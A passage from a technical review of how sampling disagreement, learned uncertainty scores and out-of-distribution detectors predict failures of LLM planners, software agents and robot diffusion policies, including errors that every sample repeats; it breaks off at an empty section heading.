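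With GPT-4 as the planner, the checks let the robot reach the same success rate with much less help. In a simulated task with blocks and bowls, checking only that the objects existed cut the share of tasks in which the robot asked the user for help from 30.1 to 8.9 percent, at a 60 percent success rate. In the kitchen, the object check and the safety question together cut it from 63 to 42 percent, at a 70 percent success rate. So many of KnowNo's questions came from options that an outside check could reject, and those questions were not evidence of what the planner could or couldn't do with such a check.

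The prompt for the safety question includes a few solved examples, and one of them is a metal bowl in a microwave, marked "False". The prompt therefore supplies the knowledge that the microwave tasks require. Without that example, a planner that had never learned about metal in microwaves would probably propose the action and then approve it. Mullen and Manocha also gave the planner an accurate list of the objects in most tests, and all the tasks involved only picking things up and putting them down.

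### Estimating the sources of uncertainty separately

CURE, a method that Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, goes further and tries to measure the planner's lack of knowledge apart from a plan's chance of success. It estimates three quantities once the planner has written a plan:

- *Clarity*: whether the instruction leaves open which object or place the user means.
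- *Familiarity*: how much the task resembles a set of known tasks.
- *Expected success*: the probability that the plan works.

Yin and colleagues count a lack of clarity or familiarity as epistemic uncertainty and a low expected success rate as intrinsic uncertainty, their term for aleatoric uncertainty.

A small Llama model reads the instruction, the scene and the plan, and all three estimates use its internal activity at the last token as a numerical representation of the task. To estimate clarity and expected success, Yin and colleagues train a small network on examples labelled as ambiguous or clear and as successful or failed. They also test a slower version that asks a language model directly whether the instruction leaves more than one choice.

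CURE uses random network distillation to estimate how unfamiliar a task is. One network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to reproduce its outputs on the known tasks. CURE treats the second network's prediction error, $A_{\text{sim}}$, as a measure of unfamiliarity, since it is small on new tasks that resemble the known ones and larger on very different tasks.

The final score combines the estimates, where $A_{\text{amb}}$ is 1 for an ambiguous instruction and 0 for a clear one, and $p$ is the expected success rate:

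$$U = 1 - (1 - 0.6\,A_{\text{amb}})\,p + 30\,A_{\text{sim}}$$

Suppose a plan has an expected success rate of 0.9. Its score is 0.70 both when the instruction is ambiguous and the task familiar, with an error of 0.002, and when the instruction is clear and the task unfamiliar, with an error of 0.02. To decide whether to ask the user or train the planner, one has to look at the separate estimates, because the score combines them.

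Yin and colleagues compared CURE with eight other methods on the kitchen tasks and with six of them on the simulated blocks and bowls. The table gives each method's rank correlation with success and a help score, which measures how fast the success rate rises as tasks are passed to a person, most uncertain first. The score is 0 if doing so raises the success rate no faster than passing tasks on at random, and 1 if the person gets exactly the tasks that would have failed.

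| Method | Kitchen: correlation | Kitchen: help score | Blocks: correlation | Blocks: help score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntroPlan, which looks up relevant knowledge first | 0.030 | 0.005 | | |
| Confidence stated in a separate chat | 0.111 | 0.120 | 0.282 | 0.301 |
| Probability of "yes" in a separate chat | 0.181 | 0.094 | | |
| Confidence stated with the plan | 0.221 | 0.236 | 0.328 | 0.293 |
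| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 0.247 | 0.273 | 0.312 | 0.320 |
| Confidence stated for each step | 0.247 | 0.297 | 0.161 | 0.192 |
| Several plans in one reply, each with a confidence | 0.254 | 0.286 | 0.155 | 0.146 |
| KnowNo, probability of the best option | 0.336 | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.351 |
| CURE without familiarity | 0.417 | 0.483 | 0.610 | 0.703 |
| CURE | 0.454 | 0.534 | 0.635 | 0.732 |
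| CURE with the slower ambiguity check added | 0.466 | 0.547 | | |

None of the eight methods samples the planner repeatedly and measures how much its plans differ. The closest one requests several plans in one reply, but that request itself prompts the model to vary them. So the experiment can't show whether CURE predicts failure better than disagreement between sampled plans does.

CURE leads the other methods by a large margin, but unlike them, it had the advantage of learning from labelled successes and failures on these kinds of task. Yin and colleagues also tuned the weights in the formula on the kitchen tasks. They acknowledge that CURE needs new training for each set of tasks and that its score is not calibrated to the success rate.

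It is also doubtful that CURE isolates missing knowledge. Its familiarity estimate depends on which tasks its own network trained on, but the kitchen planner was a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, which may have extensive knowledge of a task that CURE's network never trained on. Familiarity also improved the kitchen help score fairly little, from 0.483 to 0.534. Expected success is supposed to capture chance events in the environment, but the network learns it from the planner's successes and failures. A plan that fails because the planner lacks knowledge therefore lowers expected success, as does one that fails because a cup is slippery.

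Ambiguity, however, seems to explain many of the failures. The slower ambiguity check had a rank correlation of 0.433 on its own, well above KnowNo's. Even this result is a little unclear, because the text describes the check as a plain yes or no, while a formula in the appendix adds familiarity and expected success to it.

### When to act, ask or retrain

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, separate ambiguity from inability more directly. Ren and colleagues assumed that the robot could carry out any plan the person chose, but Yuan and colleagues check this. Their robot runs on a policy, a trained network that turns camera images into arm movements. They sample ten movement sequences, predict the result of each with a learned simulator, and have a vision-language model describe the results in words. The software groups descriptions that mean the same and adds the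 option "none of the above". A language model then scores the options, and only those that meet a conformal threshold stay.

The robot acts if only one description remains. If several options remain, it asks the user. If only "none of the above" remains, it requests a human demonstration, because none of the ten movements does what the user wants.

Agreement between the samples can be a symptom of inability here. Suppose the user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten movements would put it in the right-hand hole. A language model that simply picks the best match tends to choose that hole with great confidence. Yuan and colleagues therefore first ask it which intentions $\theta$ the instruction $L$ could express and how likely each is, and then score the descriptions $\ell$ for each intention:

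$$P(y \mid \ell, L) = \sum_\theta P(y \mid \ell, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid L)$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to the user being left-handed, then "none of the above" also gets about 0.1, but the samples are unanimous, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem.

Yuan and colleagues compared this with a method that asks for help when an ensemble of policies disagrees, and with one where a person watches and steps in when needed. They measured how much of the time a person intervened, counting each question to the user as one time step.

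| | Their method | Person decides | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Inserting a block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Simulated nut and peg | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Ensemble disagreement led to the most requests for help in all three tasks. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to variation between movements that would all have worked.

However, the corrections people gave Yuan and colleagues' system were not obviously better for learning than those collected through ensemble disagreement. On the cup task, training on the corrections raised their system's success rate from 85 to 90 percent for clear instructions and from 65 to 80 percent for ambiguous ones. Corrections collected through ensemble disagreement improved the original policy by the same 5 and 15 points. On the block task, their system gained 5 points for clear instructions and 15 for ambiguous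 ones, while ensemble disagreement gained 0 and 5. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so 5 points is a single trial.

"Incapable" in this work also means only that the policy's samples did not include the required movement. A policy that chooses the left hole in a fifth of its samples will never choose it in ten tries about 11 percent of the time. The robot would then request a demonstration of something it can already do. The whole procedure also depends on the simulator and the descriptions being correct, which Yuan and colleagues assume.

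### Repeated runs of the same agent

Studies of software agents do measure disagreement between whole runs. Mehta, whose counts of consistent and inconsistent questions appeared earlier, also tested how well various measures of disagreement predicted a wrong majority answer. The best measure for each model had an AUROC between 0.62 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 0.78 (Gemini 3 Pro). These figures are slightly inflated because he picked the best measure after seeing the results. Disagreement still predicted wrong answers clearly better than the models' ratings of their own confidence from 0 to 100, which had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55 for the three models he tested.

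The signal was useful for deciding when to withhold an answer. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude and GPT-5 were right 87 to 88 percent of the time, up from 74 to 82 percent for single runs, but they answered only 54 to 62 percent of the questions. Gemini hardly improved, from 72 to 73 percent, although its number of distinct action sequences had been the best predictor of all. A majority vote of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points for any model.

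Varied runs go with wrong answers partly because hard questions produce both. Mehta tried to remove the effect of difficulty by grouping the questions by how often the four models got them right. On easy questions, consistent runs were more accurate than inconsistent ones by 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5. There was no difference for Claude, which got nearly all of them right. When Mehta instead controlled for difficulty as a continuous variable, the correlation between variety and correctness was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for Llama and GPT-5, and about zero for Claude. So difficulty accounts for most of the relation in every model except Gemini.

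On the hard questions, models were often wrong even when their runs were consistent. Mehta counted 61 such consistent cases, and the program marked 52 of them wrong. About 30 percent of those 52 were marking errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the key had "Pasek & Paul", which leaves about 36 wrong answers out of 61.

### Where the runs part ways

Runs usually diverge early. In Mehta's experiment, Llama's runs first differed at the second step on about half of the questions, while Claude's and GPT-5's did so on only 4 to 6 percent. Yagubyan found that 60 percent of first differences came within the first two steps for agents that call a wider range of tools.

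These early differences mostly don't predict failure, which limits their use to a monitor meant to stop bad runs before they do damage. In Mehta's data, agreement at the second step predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. Two agents can open different documents and find the same fact. Similarly, the household agents that Ma and colleagues studied began their search in different places and all delivered the salt shaker. An agent can also take the same wrong second step in every run, which leaves no difference to detect.

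Yagubyan recommends comparing an agent's first one or two tool calls with those of a reference run, and claims that this captures 60 percent of the variation in behaviour. The data support only the weaker claim that 60 percent of diverging runs have begun to diverge by then. This figure doesn't measure how many of those runs go on to fail, and the comparison also requires knowing that the reference run was a good one.

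*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) compares how similar a model's internal activity is early in repeated runs of the same question with how much the runs vary in length. The more similar the activity at the fourth step, the less the lengths varied, with a correlation of −0.35 over 94 questions. Lengths varied about four times as much in the quarter of questions with the least similar activity as in the quarter with the most similar. This result relates two kinds of agreement between runs, and an agent that has settled on a wrong approach could show both.

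### Ambiguity or missing expertise

For software agents, ambiguity is the clearest cause of disagreement so far. Yagubyan compared clear and ambiguous tasks across six models and found that ambiguity reduced one measure of consistency by 0.74 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. The choice of model had no significant effect on that measure, but Llama 3.3 70B differed clearly from the other models on another, the similarity of tool sequences. KnowNo's requests for help also depended heavily on the wording. Although the planner's knowledge stayed the same, the simulated robot asked for help on 18 percent of tasks when the instruction used an unusual name for an object, 69 percent when it gave a vague direction, and 79 percent when it gave a vague number.

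No study here isolates missing expertise as the cause of disagreement between sampled plans. To do that, researchers would have to keep the instructions clear and the tasks equally difficult, change only what the planner knows, and see whether its plans disagree more when it knows less. Mehta's control for difficulty can't replace such a test, because he defined difficulty by how often the four models succeeded. If all four lack the same knowledge, the question counts as hard, and even one model's lack of knowledge makes the question look harder.

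Comparisons between models come somewhat closer, because the tasks stay the same while the planner changes, but their results conflict. In Mehta's experiment, Llama averaged 4.2 distinct action sequences per question and Gemini 3.2, yet Llama was slightly more accurate, at 74 percent against 72. In KnowNo's kitchen experiment, the planner with GPT-3.5 needed more help than the one with PaLM-2L, as one would expect if it had less expertise. But GPT-3.5 also favoured options D and E regardless of their content, and Ren and colleagues report that this hurt its performance. Its extra requests for help may be due as much to the question format as to any lack of knowledge about kitchens.

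## Disagreement between sampled robot movements

A robot's plan can also be a short movement, written as numbers such as the positions of its gripper over the next second or two. Software can measure the distance between two such plans directly, without needing a language model to judge whether they mean the same thing. But two movements that are far apart can both be good, so distance alone is a poor sign of failure.

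### How a diffusion policy samples a movement

Many robots of this kind run on a diffusion policy, a network that learns from human demonstrations and produces movements by removing noise. During training, software adds random noise to demonstrated movements, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy movement and the robot's observations. To produce a new movement, the software starts with pure noise $A^R$ and removes a little of it in each of $R$ steps. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, write one step as

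$$A^{r-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(A^r, O, r),\ \sigma_r^2 I\big)$$

Here $O$ is what the robot observes, $\mu$ is the noisy movement after the network's correction, and $\sigma_r$ sets how much fresh noise the step adds. $A^0$ is the finished movement. If the software starts again from different noise, it produces another sampled plan for the same observation. A related method, flow matching, draws noise only at the start and then follows a learned path to the movement.

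The diffusion policies that Römer and colleagues tested take 100 steps to produce 16 actions. The robot carries out the first four or eight, observes the scene again and samples a new movement.

### Left or right of an obstacle

Suppose half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle 29 cm to the left of its centre, and the other half 29 cm to the right. A policy that has learned both routes uses each in about half its samples, so the standard deviation of its sideways position is 29 cm. A policy that has learned nothing useful might spread its samples evenly over a one-metre-wide band that includes the obstacle, and its standard deviation would also be 29 cm.

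Entropy distinguishes these two cases. If we sort positions into 10 cm bins, the first policy has an entropy of 0.69 nats and the second has 2.30. Römer and colleagues use entropy in a score called action-chunk entropy (ACE). They sort the sampled positions for each future moment into bins along each dimension, estimate the entropy, and add up the results over the whole movement.

ACE still depends only on how the samples cluster. If half passed on the left and half hit the obstacle, the entropy would again be 0.69 nats.

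### Comparing plans that overlap in time

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, take a different approach. A good policy may pass an obstacle on either side, they argue, but it shouldn't keep changing its mind. Their monitor, STAC (statistical temporal action consistency), therefore compares a policy's current samples with those from a moment earlier:

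1. At time $t$, sample a batch of movements, each $h$ actions long.
2. Let the robot carry out the first $k$ actions of one movement.
3. At time $t+k$, sample a new batch. Both batches now contain actions for the $h-k$ moments from $t+k$ to $t+h-1$.
4. Compute a statistical distance $\hat D$ between the two batches over those shared moments.
5. Add it to a running total, and raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold $\gamma$.

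After $j$ rounds, at time $t = jk$, the total is

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\ \tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big)$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the earlier distribution over the shared moments and $\tilde\pi$ the later one. A policy that produces only one action at a time has no shared moments. For that reason *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection, could not apply STAC to a robot model named OpenVLA.

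Agia and colleagues collected successful runs in familiar conditions, 50 per simulated task and 10 for a real robot. They took each run's final total and set the threshold $\gamma$ at the 95th percentile of those totals. This bounds the rate of false alarms in successful runs, but, as with KnowNo's conformal threshold, only while conditions stay the same. It does not bound the rate of missed failures, which would require failed runs for calibration.

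One choice for $\hat D$ is the maximum mean discrepancy. Let $s$ be a similarity that is near 1 for two close movements and near 0 for two distant ones. With $x$ and $x'$ from the earlier batch and $y$ and $y'$ from the later one, the squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}[s(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[s(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[s(x,y)]$$

For the obstacle, let $s$ be 1 for two movements on the same side and 0 otherwise:

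| Earlier batch | Later batch | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0 |
| All left | All left | 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 2 |

A complete change of side gives the largest distance, as intended. The third row shows a drawback, because a policy that has merely settled on one side also adds to the total. Römer and colleagues found that STAC performs poorly for this reason on tasks with several good movements.

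STAC measures how much the distribution of plans changes over time, not how much the plans within a batch disagree, as the first row shows. A policy that stayed evenly split would score zero, even if the movements the robot carried out kept changing sides. STAC's results are therefore only indirect evidence about disagreement between plans sampled at one moment.

### Detection rates

Agia and colleagues trained a diffusion policy for each of four tasks. Three were simulated: pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, closing a box with two robots, and covering an object with two robots. In the fourth, a real robot pushed a chair. The test scenes included objects whose sizes or positions fell outside the range covered by the demonstrations. In the box task, the policy succeeded in 91 percent of familiar scenes but only 41 percent of changed ones. That drop is fairly good evidence of an expertise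 gap, since the additional failures occurred in a recognisable kind of scene.

The table gives results for the box task, with familiar and changed scenes combined.

| Detector | Failures detected | Successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the sampled movements | 26% | 96% |
| Distance of the observation from familiar ones | 94% | 70% |
| Policy's error when it denoises its own movements | 100% | 91% |
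| STAC | 99% | 94% |

Variance, the simplest measure of disagreement here, missed about three quarters of the failures. Distance from familiar observations detected most failures, but in changed scenes it raised an alarm in every run, including the successful ones. The denoising error did nearly as well as STAC. But on the T-shaped block, which the robot can approach from several directions, only STAC had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes) above 90 percent.

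The share of STAC's alarms that are correct still depends on how common failure is. In familiar scenes, where only 9 percent of runs failed, STAC detected every failure but also flagged 6 percent of successful runs, so about 62 percent of its alarms were correct. In changed scenes, about 95 percent were correct.

The test with the chair had only 10 failures and 10 successes. STAC detected eight failures and variance six, with one false alarm each.

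### Robots that fail consistently

A robot can also fail by stalling, drifting slowly away from its task, or putting an object in the wrong place without hesitation. Successive batches match in these cases, so STAC has little to detect. When Agia and colleagues changed the box and covering tasks in ways that mostly caused failures of this kind, STAC detected only 44 percent of the failures.

They therefore added a second monitor, a vision-language model that watches the robot's progress. It receives a description of the task, the video so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, writes out its reasoning, and then answers "ok" or "failure". The robot stops if either monitor raises an alarm. In the same tests, the two monitors together detected 93 percent of failures, with a 7 percent increase in the rate of false alarms. With the chair, the two monitors detected all ten failures and still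 raised one false alarm.

The progress monitor can find a missed gap because it compares the robot's behaviour with the goal, which STAC never uses. But with GPT-4o, it detected only 77 percent of the failures in the main box test, where the robot's mistakes were often hard to see. Given one image instead of a video, it classified every successful run as a failure. It also took 14 seconds on average to answer, which may be acceptable for a stalled robot but not for one about to hit something.

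### Alarms that come late

STAC's running total grows with the length of a run. Suppose successful runs last 20 rounds and add 0.1 per round, so they end near 2, and the threshold is 2.5. A stuck robot whose plans are as consistent as usual also adds 0.1 per round, so it crosses the threshold in round 26 only because it hasn't finished.

This seems to happen in practice. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, found that in nearly all their tests STAC raised its alarm only after the average successful run would have ended. Römer and colleagues similarly found that running totals could be more accurate than sums over recent rounds only, but mainly where failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones.

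In their main comparison, Römer and colleagues gave STAC a sliding window of 15 rounds. Its balanced accuracy was then 71 percent on the T-shaped block runs that Agia and colleagues had published, well below the original result of over 90 percent. Römer and colleagues also averaged over ten thresholds, so the window may not explain the whole difference. But some of STAC's original success probably came from detecting that a run was taking too long, which a timer could do without sampling any plans.

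### Sampled movements against unfamiliar input

Other detectors check whether the robot's observations are familiar, without using the movements. PCA-kmeans groups observations from successful runs into clusters and measures how far a new one lies from the nearest cluster. RND-OE applies random network distillation, the method behind CURE's familiarity estimate, to the policy's internal representation of its observations. logpZO trains a flow model that turns familiar observations into ordinary random noise and unfamiliar ones into unusually large values.

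Römer and colleagues compared these detectors with STAC and ACE on three simulated and two real tasks. The detectors learned only from successful runs. The table gives averages over the five tasks, with detection time as a share of the longest permitted run.

| Detector | What it uses | Failures detected | Successes without an alarm | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
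| PCA-kmeans | observations | 99% | 24% | 61% | 0.09 |
| RND-OE | observations | 89% | 45% | 67% | 0.18 |
| logpZO | observations | 55% | 84% | 69% | 0.35 |
| STAC | sampled movements | 52% | 83% | 68% | 0.42 |
| ACE | sampled movements | 92% | 56% | 74% | 0.25 |
| ACE and RND-OE together | both | 92% | 65% | 78% | 0.30 |

ACE has the best average of the single detectors, while STAC is about level with two of the three that look for unfamiliar observations. The ranking changes from task to task. The best detector of unfamiliar observations beat both sampling methods at sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a chair, though by only 2 points at sorting and stacking. STAC detected just 9 percent of failures at sorting. Both sampling methods clearly did better with the T-shaped block. At folding a rope into a pretzel, ACE had the best balanced accuracy, at 82 percent, but STAC's 67 percent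 was below RND-OE's 72.

These averages warrant some caution because Römer and colleagues developed ACE and RND-OE themselves and chose every detector's window and threshold type by its results on these same tasks. Each real task also had only 20 test runs.

Xu and colleagues got a result more favourable to detecting unfamiliar input. They compared nine scores on four simulated tasks, with and without a sudden shift of the camera, using two measures of accuracy, for 16 comparisons in all. Their own method, logpZO, came first in 9 (they report 10 in the text) and STAC in 4. STAC needed 256 sampled movements at every step, which took 1.45 seconds on their hardware, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO. They left STAC out of their tests on real robots because they considered it too slow.

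Neither detecting unfamiliar scenes nor detecting disagreement between sampled movements is reliably better. In Römer and colleagues' comparison, the best average result came from raising an alarm only when both signs appeared. When either sign was enough, with the same type of threshold, 95 percent of successful runs set off an alarm. So a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, and its movements can vary harmlessly in a familiar one. Missing knowledge is a more likely explanation when both signs appear than when there is only disagreement.

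None of these detectors guarantees a limit on missed failures. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) set targets for both false alarms and missed failures, using a detector that reads the policy's internal activity and must be trained on labelled failures. On tasks it had not seen, the detector met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86 percent of the runs for which they could certify a threshold, compared with 0 to 21 percent for earlier detectors. The limits are therefore less reliable on new tasks, where an expertise gap is also most likely.

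### When an ensemble stops tracking errors

The same problem affects disagreement between separately trained models. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) studied world models, which are networks that predict what will happen if a robot takes certain actions. One experiment used five predictors, trained from different random seeds, to model a simulated running animal. Vakalis measured how much the five disagreed about a future state and compared this with the size of their errors.

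| Actions | Rank correlation of disagreement with error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by a policy that performs the task | 0.678 | 0.635 to 0.719 |
| Random | 0.027 | −0.029 to 0.080 |

Disagreement was a fairly good guide to which predictions were wrong when the actions were familiar. For random actions the result was inconclusive, though the interval rules out anything stronger than a very weak relation. A follow-up varied the starting situation and the actions separately, and the relation weakened as either became less familiar.

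The five predictors shared one image encoder, so they were not fully independent and may have made some of the same mistakes. Their predicted futures also varied less than the real ones and moved towards the training data. That could make the predictors agree on something familiar while the animal does something else, although Vakalis doesn't claim to have found the cause. The experiment also measured errors in prediction, and a robot can sometimes complete its task despite them.

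These results come from an ensemble of five predictors, which can separate hypotheses that samples from one model mix together. If their disagreement gives almost no indication of error under random actions, samples from just one predictor would presumably do no better, though Vakalis did not test this.

In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) add that a single model's entropy may still rise in unfamiliar situations, but only as a side effect. They also describe an earlier study in which disagreement between policies tracked task success better than six other scores, including some based on entropy. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, making small changes to one model's parameters and measuring how much its actions change.

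Keller and colleagues' own method needs only one policy and no repeated samples. It measures how well the training demonstrations cover a new observation. If $z$ is the policy's internal representation of that observation and $Z$ contains those of the demonstrations, the score is

$$u(z) = k(z,z) - k(z,Z)\,(K_{ZZ} + \lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z)$$

The kernel $k$ is 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The matrix $K_{ZZ}$ contains the kernel's values for all pairs of demonstrations, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With a single demonstration at distance $d$, a kernel of width $\ell$ and a negligible $\lambda$, the score is $1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$. This is 0 at the demonstration, 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.98 at $2\ell$.

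On a set of simulated household tasks, this score did about as well as disagreement between two policies at ranking tasks by how often the robot failed, and it was up to 50 times faster to compute. Keller and colleagues caution that the benchmark mostly tests whether a score can identify which tasks the demonstrations cover, and only weakly tests whether it can pick out the hard situations within one task. Identifying poorly covered tasks is still useful for finding expertise gaps, since a gap concerns a whole kind of task. But the score does not measure whether the demonstrated movement was right, so it would be close to zero for a familiar scene in which the policy had learned a mistake.

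## Errors that every sample repeats

A language model can also learn a mistake and repeat it in every sample. If all ten plans for the soup put the metal pot in the microwave, their agreement share is 1, and nothing prompts anyone to check them. Such an error therefore matters more for safety than a false alarm.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define these errors precisely. A model answers a question once by greedy decoding and then $k$ more times at a temperature above 0. If the greedy answer $r^g$ is wrong and

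$$r_1 \equiv r_2 \equiv \dots \equiv r_k \equiv r^g$$

where $\equiv$ stands for having the same meaning, the model has made a repeated error. Tan and colleagues took 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and used mutual entailment to compare meanings. Every other wrong answer counts as a scattered error, even if 14 of the 15 samples match it.

The number of errors that every sample repeats depends on the temperature. Suppose a model has two possible one-token answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1. In a set of fifteen samples, all are wrong 21 percent of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.988, and all fifteen are wrong 83 percent of the time.

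A single error repeated in every sample does not by itself amount to a gap in expertise that checking for disagreement would miss, but a model that has learned that metal is safe in a microwave would probably repeat that error on many kitchen tasks.

### Larger models repeat as many errors

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, five from the Qwen2.5 family and four from the Llama 3 family. The models answered science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more.

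Repeated errors make agreement less useful as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 300 scattered errors and 100 repeated ones on 1,000 questions, and a larger model makes 100 of each. Suppose also that semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.88 on scattered errors and 0.46 on repeated ones. If the entropies of right answers are distributed the same way in both models, the AUROC for all errors is the average of these two scores, weighted by the number of errors of each kind. It falls from 0.78 for the small model to 0.67 for the larger one.

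Wrong answer keys could explain part of the trend. If a key is wrong, a better model is more likely to give the true answer every time, which the grader then records as a repeated error. Tan and colleagues compared 300 of their grader's decisions with human judgement and found one disagreement, but this kind of check mostly finds mistakes in applying the key rather than mistakes in the key itself.

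All nine models also date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for newer ones. The problem has not disappeared, though. In Ding's audit, about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's errors came with high agreement.

### A score near chance by definition

To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built one test set with only repeated errors and another with only scattered errors, and added an equal number of right answers to each. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on repeated errors and 0.88 on scattered ones.

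The 0.46 follows largely from how they chose the errors. An answer on which all samples agree has an entropy of 0, or very close to it if someone samples again. No right answer can have a lower entropy, so a repeated error can at best tie with a right answer, and a tie counts as half in an AUROC. If a fraction $f$ of the right answers also has zero entropy, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} f$$

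Semantic entropy would score 0.46 if 92 percent of the right answers had zero entropy. The result confirms that agreement can't reveal an error that every sample shares, though this was clear without an experiment.

The results for other detectors are more informative. This table gives AUROC averages over four models and both question sets, calculated from the published scores.

| Detector | Repeated errors | Scattered errors |
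|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Classifier on internal activity, trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Classifier on internal activity, trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Token probability also loses accuracy, partly because these errors are defined by repetition and a model usually gives a high probability to an answer it repeats every time. The classifiers do worse too, although the definition doesn't force them to in the same way. So repeated errors look more like right answers even in the model's internal activity.

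Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's internal activity alone may not be enough to detect repeated errors. That seems a little too pessimistic, because a score of 0.81 is far above chance. The activity holds some information about these errors that the model's samples don't show, but using it requires labelled errors, preferably from the same kind of task.

### Splitting up agreement on a wrong answer

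Samples could agree on a wrong answer because the model strongly prefers it on that question, or because something else makes the samples go wrong together. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tried to separate these using the samples from Ding's audit. They took the sets of 50 samples whose most common answer was wrong and measured

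$$\Gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{most common answer wrong}]}{(1-p)/(C-1)}$$

Here $a$ is the agreement share, $p$ is the fraction of all samples that are right, and $C$ is the number of possible answers. The denominator is the share of samples each wrong answer would get if errors were spread evenly. For GPT-4.1 on the four-option GPQA questions, $p$ is 0.474, so the denominator is 0.175. The index is 4.94, so when GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong, an average of 87 percent of its samples gave that answer.

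Zhang and colleagues then simulated sets of 50 independent samples under three assumptions:

- *No preference.* The model's errors spread evenly over the wrong answers. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, this produces an average agreement share of only about 0.38.
- *A fixed preference for each question.* The simulation takes the model's accuracy and its favourite wrong answers from other students' samples of the same question. This gives about 0.79.
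- *A preference that varies from set to set.* Each simulated set of 50 samples gets its own favourite wrong answers.

The mechanical coverage, $\phi$, is the share of the observed agreement that a fixed preference reproduces. Across the models and prompts in the audit, $\phi$ was 81 to 93 percent on GPQA but only 59 to 78 percent on the AIME mathematics problems. When the preference could vary, the simulation produced 1.4 to 2.1 times the observed agreement on AIME, more than enough to account for the agreement that a fixed preference did not reproduce.

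Zhang and colleagues also sampled five open-weight models with one fixed prompt, taking four sets of 32 samples per question. On both GPQA and AIME, a fixed preference reproduced all the agreement, with $\phi$ between 1.00 and 1.06. The small excess over 1 matches the error they expected from estimating preferences with few samples.

They present this as a contrast between GPT-4.1 and open-weight models, but acknowledge that the two groups' samples were also collected differently. The collection method seems the more likely explanation. Separate samples from one model with one prompt are independent draws from one distribution, so a simulation using that distribution should reproduce their agreement. In Ding's data, however, each student wrote a different prompt. If one prompt makes GPT-4.1 answer "12" every time and another makes it always answer "15", each student sees complete agreement.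 A simulation that draws each answer half the time would give an agreement share of only about 0.56.

On this reading, samples repeat an error because the model gives it a high probability under that prompt. Zhang and colleagues stress that the decomposition does not show why that probability is high.

A different prompt can sometimes expose the error. For GPT-4.1-mini, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of sample sets for the same question and found that the most common answer changed in 40 percent of cases on GPQA and 82 percent on AIME. Even when at least 98 percent of the samples agreed, it changed in 17 percent of cases on GPQA. These figures include changes to and from right answers, and the records don't show everything that differed between the sets. Still, they are a good reason to sample from more than one prompt.

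### Where the wrong preference comes from

Tan and colleagues suggest that repeated errors come from widespread misconceptions in the training data or from biases that developers introduce when they later train a model on examples, but they tested neither cause. The best evidence for the first explanation is indirect. In *OpenHalDet*, methods based on repeated samples did much worse on questions about common misconceptions than on trivia, although the two question sets also differ in other ways.

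Ding adds that every sample may apply the same memorised shortcut. Some errors did persist when the prompt changed. On 28 percent of the GPQA questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with at least 80 percent agreement and at most 30 percent of the samples right. On two questions whose answer key is B, students using different models and prompts all got C as the majority answer. An unlucky prompt wording can hardly cause errors like these, although only two or three students tested a typical question. A shortcut could cause them, but so could a misconception or a wrong answer key.

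Position habits are the cause with the most direct support, from Ding's test with shuffled options. But they only apply when the prompt contains a list, so they can't explain the repeated errors on TriviaQA, whose questions have no options.

Reasoning before answering may make repetition worse, as the title of *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) suggests.

### Letting the model check itself

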